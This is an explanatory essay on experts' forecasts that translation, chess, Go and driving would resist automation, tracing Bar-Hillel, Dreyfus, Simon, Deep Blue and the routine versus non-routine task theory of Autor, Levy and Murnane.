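# Tasks experts thought machines could not do, and how chess, Go and later results changed their forecasts

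## What it means to say a task resists automation

Since the first electronic computers, experts have named tasks they thought no machine would soon perform. These included playing chess or the board game Go at a high level, driving through traffic, writing poetry and proving theorems. Most seemed to need intuition, creativity or abstract reasoning. Machines have since done many of them. Experts often published their reasons along with their forecasts, so readers can check which kinds of reasoning held up, and whether a machine's success at one task changed what experts expected of the next.

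Economists who study automation distinguish a task, which is one piece of work with a recognisable result, from an occupation, which is made up of many tasks. Translating a letter is a task, but a translator also advises clients and takes responsibility for mistakes, so a machine can take over the task without eliminating the occupation.

### The box in the pen

Translation is an example of a task that machines now do but that an expert, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, once called out of reach. In June 1952 he was probably the only person working on machine translation full-time, according to *Machine Translation* (2024) by Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he listed what a good translator of novels needs, including knowledge of the author's life and society, imagination and "some original creative ability". Time's *Translation Trouble* described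 the job to the public as requiring abilities "that cannot be built into a machine".

Bar-Hillel had still hoped that machines could translate technical prose well, but in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) he gave up on any high-quality translation without a human editor. His argument rested on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy named Little John finds his missing toy box. Any reader of English takes the pen to be a playpen, because readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. Giving a computer that knowledge would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd, since people also infer endless further facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows that a room holds eight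 chairs, for example, also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine. Bar-Hillel (1962) later wrote that unaided machine translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators.

In *You, human* (2024), the translator Michael Farrell had three systems translate the toy-box passage into Italian. Google Translate and DeepL translated "pen" as *recinto*, an enclosure, while GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, translated it as *penna*, the writing tool.

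Broader tests also count against Bar-Hillel's forecast. In the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation's annual competition, professional annotators marked errors in translations by machines and by people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Literary texts, considered hopeless in 1954, were the easiest for the machines. That result deserves some caution because the organisers deliberately chose difficult documents for news, speech and social media but not for fiction, and the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site.

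Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined earlier rounds of the competition and could roughly date the change. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. But annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair, so machines that beat the human translation have sometimes beaten a rather poor one.

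Good systems can still mistranslate sentences like Bar-Hillel's. For the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues collected 3,456 inputs across 109 languages on which leading systems fail. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as women in Czech, although the men's record implies that they are men. Contributors chose inputs that systems got wrong, so the collection shows which errors remain but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

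### Four different claims

Bar-Hillel's paper moves between several claims without marking the change. "No imaginable program" denies that the thing is possible at all. Elsewhere he rules it out only for the foreseeable future, and by the end he is talking about effort: the last 20% of the work will take many times the labour of the first 80%. People who say that a task resists automation may mean any of the following:

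- No machine could do it in principle, however much time and money went into the attempt.
- No machine can do it now.
- A machine could do it, but the cost would be too high.
- A machine could do it at a bearable cost, but people will not adopt it.

A single working machine refutes the claim that no machine could do a task even in principle. It does not refute an earlier claim that machines could not yet do the task, which may have been true when it was made.

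Perfect chess is possible for a machine in principle but infeasible in practice. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. He estimated that there were 10<sup>120</sup> lines and that a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 10<sup>106</sup> years.) Playing skilful chess is a different task, which Shannon thought a computer could do tolerably well.

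Adoption depends on things that tests of ability don't measure. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) attributes much of the gap between what AI could do and what employers let it do to fear of loss. It argues that managers hesitate to hand high-stakes decisions to a system that fails unpredictably, because someone will be held responsible for a rare disaster. Zouhar and colleagues suggest something similar about translation, where one serious mistake may be enough to break a user's trust. Forecasters therefore often ask only whether a task is feasible, meaning that someone could build a machine to do it, whether or not anyone would use it.

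### Three grounds for the verdict

Experts have mostly reached these verdicts by one of three routes.

Bar-Hillel argued from how people do the task, as did the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Centrone and colleagues summarize Dreyfus as holding that translation and problem-solving need a specifically human way of taking in a situation as a whole. Such an argument fails when a machine gets the same result in a different way. Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had proposed in 1949 that a computer could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. Centrone and colleagues use the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her" to illustrate how it came to work for computers too. A statistical system that has counted word patterns in a large body of translated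 novels might give the French verb for crouching a probability of 0.9 and the noun for the bird 0.1, because "football" appears nearby, even though nobody has told the system what a football is. Bar-Hillel was right that a dictionary would not be enough, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia.

Other forecasts extrapolate from measured progress, which goes wrong when the quantity measured is not the one that limits progress on the task. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and estimated that hardware would match the human brain in less than fifty. He also predicted that robots would be able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Computers reached the billion operations per second he said this would require, but the robot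 cooks did not arrive.

The same mistake can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In a 2015 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher criticised the economist David Autor for treating the present weaknesses of warehouse robots and self-driving cars as lasting ones. Danaher added that a machine need not resemble the worker it replaces, and gave the example of a swarm of drones with spray nozzles that could paint houses.

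The remaining route is to poll experts. A poll goes wrong when the respondents share a blind spot or interpret a vague question differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises doubts about calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen) and about the independence of the institutions that produce forecasts. Machine translation researchers polled in 1960 might well have predicted early success, since Bar-Hillel complained that they believed it was "just around the corner". In 1950, Shannon had listed translating machines among developments possible in the immediate future. Success came decades later than the optimists expected, but Bar-Hillel was also wrong that it would never come.

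### Dating and scoring a forecast

Forecasts without dates are hard to check. "Not in the foreseeable future" has no deadline, and "never" can be proved wrong but not right. Surveys of experts therefore ask for probabilities and years. A forecaster might give a machine a 10% chance of doing some task by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. The 50% year, 2040, is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, not a prediction that it will happen that year. If a machine does the task in 2031, the forecast looks too late, but it had allowed at least a 10% chance of this happening by then.

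The Brier score measures such misses as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a program a 20% chance of beating a champion within five years, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the program wins and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A single forecast is weak evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster should see events given a 20% chance happen one time in five. Over ten such forecasts with two wins, the average score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50%.

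### Moravec's paradox

Experts tend to judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them, and that turned out to be a poor guide. Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose programs could already reason about as well as college freshmen. The best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized machines that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

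Moravec concluded that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting". Tasks that were hard for people were often easier for machines than seeing, walking or grasping, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains have become very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly without noticing because they have had no competition. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

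He offered this in hindsight, and it is easy to fit an evolutionary explanation to results that are already known. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the idea measurable, on the reasoning that people differ little in skills that evolution has had a long time to refine, so low variation between people should mark the tasks that are hard for AI. Even so, the boundary between easy and hard tasks has moved. Moravec put common-sense knowledge on the hard side, and in 2015 Danaher still listed natural language, along with running over rough ground, among the skills that engineers had struggled to automate. Polanyi's paradox, a related idea, is that people know how to do many things whose rules they cannot state.

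### The AI effect

When a machine succeeds at a task, people may change their minds about the machine or about the task. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, called it an "odd paradox" of the field that other disciplines absorb each success, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to regard it as "just computation". Shannon had predicted in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

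The reasoning this label describes can be sound, even though the label suggests bad faith. Suppose experts believe that a task needs insight, and a machine then does it by a method in which nobody can find any. Either the method contains insight in some unfamiliar form or the task never needed it. The second conclusion may well be correct, and it would be a discovery about the task. Critics of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, reasoned this way when they attributed the win to brute force. But even if the conclusion is correct, the original forecast was still wrong, because it rested on a mistaken belief about what the task needed.

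Farrell's argument is a good test of the difference between drawing an inference and changing the criterion after a machine meets it. He watched two systems pick the enclosure sense of "pen" but still concluded that Bar-Hillel was right, because the systems have no sense of size and the sentence is ambiguous even for people (John might live on a farm). A correct *recinto* does not prove a grasp of size. But Bar-Hillel claimed that no program could select the right meaning except by an arbitrary trick whose "futility would show itself in the next example", and general-purpose translation systems do not work by such a trick.

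No amount of data will settle all of this disagreement. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes researchers who draw opposite conclusions from the same papers and test results because they started with different ideas of what intelligence is.

### Why games, and how programs play them

Shannon gave reasons for starting with chess that apply to most of the games that followed. The rules define which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People generally thought that playing well required thinking, and a board with separate squares and pieces suits a digital computer. Games also have ranked human players, so a researcher can say that a machine is in the world's top 100. Translation has no such clear measure, and Zouhar and colleagues ask what it could even mean for a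 translation to be 90% or 86% correct. A win over a champion makes a good milestone because anyone can check it and forecasters can predict when it will happen.

The oldest method for playing such games is search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Assuming Black picks the reply that is worst for White, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Search is difficult because the work grows quickly as it looks further ahead. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by roughly a thousand.

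The program has to stop searching somewhere, so it needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores the positions where the search ends. Shannon's formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The value of the position is White's score minus Black's. A side with a rook against a bishop, and four more legal moves, is ahead by 5 − 3 + 0.4 = 2.4 points. Shannon warned that the formula misleads in the middle of an exchange, such as when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, so the program should keep searching until the position is quiet.

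Shannon chose those numbers himself, partly by guesswork. In Scientific American the same year, he wrote that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it "will not learn by its mistakes". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers that no one sets by hand. During training, the computer runs the network on an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. In a game, the network can replace the hand-written formula for estimating who is winning, or suggest which moves are worth searching.

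The examples can come from records of human games or from self-play, in which the program plays copies of itself and trains on the results. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both. Self-play works well in games because the rules are complete, so a computer can simulate millions of games exactly and score each one by its final result, without a human judge.

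## Chess: a game thought to need insight, won by fast search

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. It took forty years for a computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, and the winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, did not play the way Simon had envisaged.

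### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's reply

The chess programs of the time gave the forecast little support. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board of six squares by six, and in 1957 a program for the IBM 704 computer played two "passable amateur games". Simon's confidence came mostly from a theory of how people play. He and his colleagues estimated that a person examines far fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move. They thought good players need so few because they use heuristics, rules of thumb about which moves to consider. Researchers could discover these rules by asking players to think aloud, and then write them into a program. In October 1960, the program that Simon, Newell and Cliff Shaw built on this plan lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35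 moves.

Chess players had doubted the forecast from the start. One of them, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing when he heard it because "I knew too much about chess".

Dreyfus based a more detailed objection on a transcript that Simon had used, in which a player remarks that an enemy rook is undefended and then calculates how to win it. Dreyfus called the calculation "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Checking every piece and its possible defenders in turn would have used up the small number of positions that people examine. He also asked why an unconscious search, if it had found the rook, would stop there and leave the player to work out the rest slowly and consciously. He argued that cues from all over the board, at the edge of awareness, make one area look promising or dangerous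 before any counting begins. He called this "zeroing in" and thought that a digital computer had nothing like it.

He also argued that rules for judging positions would be circular. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on what attacks and defends it, who is ahead, who is on the offensive and whether a forced checkmate is possible, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer broke the circle with a crude definition, the program would play crudely, and otherwise it would never finish. Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they make a definition only as precise as the situation requires.

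Later writers have often overstated Dreyfus's forecast. *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he was only reporting the 1960 game. His remark that no program could "play even amateur chess" described the programs of 1965. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a June 1966 magazine piece correctly presented it as a claim about what computers could not yet do. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* attributes to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), an update of his 1972 book, the view that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. That would have been an odd claim in 1992, when computers were already beating grandmasters. The 1965 paper makes no such claim, and even predicts that a chess player who could let a machine do the counting out would be "a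 formidable opponent".

Dreyfus did make a forecast, though, and it was wrong. He put chess and Go in a class of tasks that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and wrote that significant progress on them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Deep Blue was still a digital computer, only much faster. Dreyfus had observed in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in checkers, logic or chess, those without had done at least as well. This pointed towards what happened, but he used it as an argument against Simon. He did not expect plain search to get far in chess, because the number of positions grows so quickly with each move.

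In 1967 AI researchers arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and he lost badly. A bulletin for AI researchers reported the result under a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". The historian Nathan Ensmenger, who tells the story in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), considers the defeat irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique. That seems right, since the critique was about how people play and how far programs could improve. But Dreyfus's description of the programs was out of date within two years. Also in 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to beat a human player in an official tournament.

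### Levy's bet and Hofstadter's general intelligence

The best-known bet on computer chess began at a party in August 1968, during a conference in Edinburgh, when David Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. As Levy recalled in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he offered to bet £500 that it would not, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. By the time Carnegie-Mellon University's *Chess match* (1977) announced a game between Levy and a computer, he was betting against four computer scientists.

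Levy won in Toronto in 1978, beating Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a mainframe, by 3½ to 1½. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the sequence as a draw, two wins for Levy, a loss and a final win. The loss is notable because the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program before 1977 had been good enough to make a formal match worthwhile.

In a 1973 passage, reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Levy also wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". The first forecast held. Levy went unbeaten in these matches until he played Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon, at the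 end of 1989. The other two failed. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 tournament games against International Masters, and the world champion lost to a computer in 1997. Levy had based his long-range forecast on "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He was probably right about the lack of progress, but the programs turned out to need faster hardware more than new concepts.

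The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he wrote that programs might beat anyone, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would also have moods, and one might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and connects it with a theme of the whole book, that a reasoner has to be able to step outside the rules it is following and think about them. Hofstadter's forecast has no date, but a program that could only play chess but beat everyone would refute it.

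### What the specialists expected

Chess programmers seem to have left individual statements but no poll that could be used to estimate the year by which they gave a computer a 50% chance of beating the best human player. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever do so. This was only one panel, but it suggests that "never" was still a respectable opinion among specialists thirteen years before a computer succeeded.

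*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by the designers of Deep Thought, divided chess programmers into an "emulation camp", who wanted computers to play as people do, and an "engineering camp", who did not care whether they did. The engineering camp took over in the 1970s, when it became clear that a program's strength rose almost in a straight line with the depth of its search. Each extra ply (one move by one side) added about 200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate tournament players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Many AI researchers disliked the idea that depth could replace knowledge, and *Computer Chess and Search* noted as late as 1991 that they did not readily accept it.

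Hsu and colleagues used the rule to forecast the strength of a machine they planned to make a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. With good pruning, each ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, so a thousandfold speed-up adds almost four plies (6<sup>4</sup> is 1,296), or nearly 800 points. Deep Thought was performing at about 2600, which implied a rating of 3400 for its successor, some 500 points above the highest rating Kasparov had reached. Hsu and colleagues expected the new machine to beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

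In January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. When Hsu's team told Kasparov about the new machine, he conceded that it might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to win by preparing for a computer's particular weaknesses and using their imagination.

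### How Deep Blue chose a move

This plan led to Deep Blue after three of the team moved to IBM. Like Shannon's 1950 program, Deep Blue combined search with an evaluation function.

Alpha-beta pruning saved the program much of the work by skipping moves that could not affect its choice. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves were worth +1, −7 and −6. Suppose the program has found that the first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move leaves White at −7. The second move must be worse than the first, whatever Black's other replies lead to, so the program can skip those replies. It still reaches the same result as a full search. If the program examines good moves first, pruning cuts the average number of moves it examines from each position to roughly the square root of the number of legal moves.

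The team also had Deep Thought search some lines more deeply than others. Programs that stop at a fixed depth are prone to the horizon effect. If the search shows the loss of a piece, the program may give up pawns just to push that loss beyond the last move it examines. Deep Thought kept searching until the position was quiet, as Shannon had advised. It also looked further wherever one side had only one good reply, since that often happens when a player is in serious trouble.

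The evaluation function scored material, piece placement, king safety, pawn structure and many other features. Deep Thought's function had about 120 adjustable weights, which the team set automatically by finding the values that best matched the moves masters chose in 900 games. For Deep Blue, the team adjusted most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. In both machines, people decided which features of a position mattered.

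Deep Blue differed from earlier chess machines mostly in speed. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed chips whose circuits generated moves and scored positions directly. He wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made Belle, an earlier champion machine, about a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 of his chips on 30 processors and examined about 200 million positions a second.

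A rough calculation shows why this was enough for chess but would not have been for Go. A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, and a typical position on the large Go board has about 250. The square roots are about 6 and 16. The table shows how long a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need to look 13 plies ahead, or six and a half moves by each side.

| Game | Positions multiply per ply by | Positions at 13 plies | Time at 200 million a second |
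|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, no pruning | 38 | 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 55,000 years |
| Chess, with pruning | 6 | 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | about 65 seconds |
| Go, with pruning | 16 | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 260 days |

The chess figure fits the search depth of six to eight moves that Ensmenger reports for Deep Blue. The table leaves out that positions are also harder to score in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair first guess at who is ahead, so a simple formula works well after a deep search. Go stones are all alike, and it may take dozens of moves to find out whether a group will survive, so even after its 260 days the machine would have had no good way to score the positions it reached.

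### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under normal tournament conditions. The match was level after four games, before Kasparov won the last two to take it 4–2. A newspaper column from that March, reproduced on Science Musings (1996), described most commentators as relieved, with some underlying unease.

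In the New York rematch of May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. He resigned the sixth after only 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

The engineers predicted the outcome correctly but expected it five years too early. Their rule also overestimated how much faster search would improve play. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which by their rule should have added a little over 600 points, enough to score about five out of six against Kasparov. Six games are too few to measure strength well, but the result doesn't suggest a gap that large.

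Kasparov and others who watched the games kept seeing signs of a mind in the machine's play. In the first game of 1996, the machine gave up a pawn for no immediate return. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", a kind he thought a computer would never make. He later learned that the machine had simply calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back.

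Late in the first game of the 1997 match, when it was already losing, Deep Blue made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Kasparov's team wondered whether the move came from very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told the writer Nate Silver years later that a bug had made the program pick a move at random.

The second game had the greatest effect. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made quiet moves that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Observers had expected a computer to take material when it could. According to a 1997 essay in the Washington Examiner, grandmasters said that if they had not known who was playing, they would have taken the machine for one of the great human players, perhaps Kasparov himself. Kasparov suspected a person had intervened. He changed his style for the rest of the match and later admitted, "I lost my fighting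 spirit."

The method described above was enough to produce all three moves, and one of them did not even require it. Strong players could judge how good a move was but were poor at telling what had produced it. Dreyfus and Simon had likewise argued from how people play chess to how a machine would have to play it.

### What people concluded

Some people saw the result as a landmark in the history of thinking machines. The jacket of a book by the computer scientist Monty Newborn put it alongside Orville Wright's first flight and the moon landing. IBM was more modest and, according to the philosopher Tim van Gelder in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, presented its machine as a harmless idiot savant. In this account, which Bill Gates echoed, Kasparov played with insight and imagination while Deep Blue merely worked through billions of possibilities. Van Gelder found it surprising that anything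 could beat the greatest player in history at the most intellectually demanding of games and still be fundamentally stupid.

A machine's success at chess is surprising only if the game requires the insight people thought it did. Davis, writing between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, pointed out that the program could not answer even basic questions about chess, such as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one. Deep Blue's designers, Hsu and colleagues, had written in 1990 that a match with Kasparov would pit one brilliant individual against the accumulated work of generations of scientists and engineers, and would not show whether machines can think.

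Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that it was possible to get around deep thinking in chess, as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory, but the article he cites for it dates from 1996, when Kasparov had won the match. Hofstadter evidently changed his mind because a machine with no general intelligence could play at that level, even though it had lost to the champion.

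Davis thought that the first match had refuted Hofstadter's forecast but supported the idea behind it. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the games, working out where the machine was weak and steering towards those positions, as he had said he would. The argument lost its best evidence a year later, though Davis had already said that the power to abstract would remain important even if a later machine overcame it in chess. By then he was defending a claim about intelligence in general, which chess could no longer test.

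Others thought chess had always been the wrong test. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord holds that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that a better test of a machine is whether it can create something, such as a work of fiction. Chess can be reduced this way, but Shannon had published that point in 1950, and people still treated chess as a test of intelligence for the next four decades. In 1973 Simon was still defending chess because a successful machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The objection was available from the beginning but became popular only after a machine won, which looks like the AI effect.

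The historian Ensmenger explains how chess came to have this role. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, defending his use of expensive computer time, called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used in much early genetics research. Chess was convenient for reasons that had little to do with thinking. Players already had a notation that computers could store, a large literature of recorded games, a rating system and tournaments that a program could enter. Search programs were also easy to write and improved with every new computer. After one of them won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely stopped trying to imitate how people choose moves.

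By relying on fast search, chess programmers gave up their field's original purpose. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, so that it would reveal something about human thought. Research meanwhile found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely instead on perception and pattern recognition. Dreyfus had described human chess fairly well, but he wrongly supposed that a machine without those abilities would have to play badly.

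McCarthy, who had bet on the machines in 1968, was disappointed by the way they won. He wrote in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding racing flies, so that "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Hofstadter makes a similar complaint in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He adds that nobody learned from the machine how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

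Some of these critics hoped that Go would be more useful to research, because a machine that won at it would presumably have to use a method of more general interest. Fast search had not come close to matching a strong human Go player, and in 1997 one scientist thought that a computer might need another hundred years to win. When Ensmenger published his history in 2011, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already proposed that researchers stop working on games and instead build machines that could cope with the physical world.

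## Driving a car: the economists' line between routine and non-routine work

Driving through a city means coping with the physical world, as Brooks wanted machines to do. A driver has to see what is on the road, guess what other people are about to do and steer accordingly, and most adults can do this while thinking about something else. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not do. They were mainly trying to explain why American firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, and for that they needed a theory of what computers can do.

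### The hypothesis

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) starts with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following a program on punched cards. The paper argues that a modern computer is enormously faster but still works by following stored instructions that specify what to do in every situation.

To write those instructions, a programmer has to know the rules of the task, and often nobody does. This is called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Driving was one of his examples, since studying the theory of the motorcar does not give anyone a driver's skill. Autor and colleagues concluded that programmers cannot write such rules into code, so the task stays with people.

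They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line was routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque were non-routine. They expected computers to affect four kinds of work differently:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
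|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing: computers make the workers more productive |
| Physical work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Truck driving, cleaning: computers make little difference |

The line had little to do with how much schooling a task needs. In a draft with the same title, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2000) noted that truck drivers and bookkeepers of the 1970s both needed only a modest education, but computers had since taken over much of the bookkeeping and hardly any of the driving. Computers could also play strong chess but could not write a persuasive legal brief, though both take skill.

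They put the idea into a formula for the output of the economy, leaving out non-routine physical work because they expected computers to affect it so little:

Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

Here L<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, C is computers, L<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds computers to routine labour, one can replace the other, but nothing can replace L<sub>N</sub>. If β is ½ and the economy has 4 units of routine input (L<sub>R</sub> + C) and 4 of non-routine labour, output is √(4 × 4) = 4. If cheaper computers raise routine input to 16, output doubles to 8, and an extra unit of non-routine labour adds twice as much as before. With no non-routine labour, output is zero however many computers there are.

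American job data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this well. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, non-routine information work grew, and both changes were larger in the industries that computerised fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that the shift in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

### A qualification that got lost

The economists limited their claims to the present. They wrote that city driving needed abilities that "cannot at present be described in terms of a set of programmable rules", and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". In a footnote, they described neural networks as software under development that had so far played little part in the spread of computers. They were more cautious in the 2000 draft, where they said they were not suggesting that such tasks could never be automated,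 only that automating them did not yet pay. The draft's one forecast about driving was that computers were unlikely to replace truck drivers "in the near future", which was true for at least the next two decades.

Levy and Murnane went further in their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. They described a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, a manoeuvre involving so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it. Bar-Hillel had also appealed to what he could imagine when he ruled out machine translation. MIT News announced the book under a firmer headline, *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, without the qualifier "at present". Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee later summarised the book as concluding that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future", in a passage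 reproduced on the web page *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*.

### What machines did next

The economist Daniel Susskind collected the counterexamples in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017), noting that a type of driverless car appeared in 2005, two years after the paper and one year after the book. That October, five driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, after none had finished the year before. The race showed fast progress, but it did not yet contradict anyone's claim about driving in cities, because a desert has no oncoming traffic to turn across. Susskind also concedes in a footnote that these early cars had a low level of autonomy.

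The cheque was a poor example, because some American banks were already using neural networks to read cheques in the late 1990s. The claim was therefore wrong about cheques even with the qualifier "at present".

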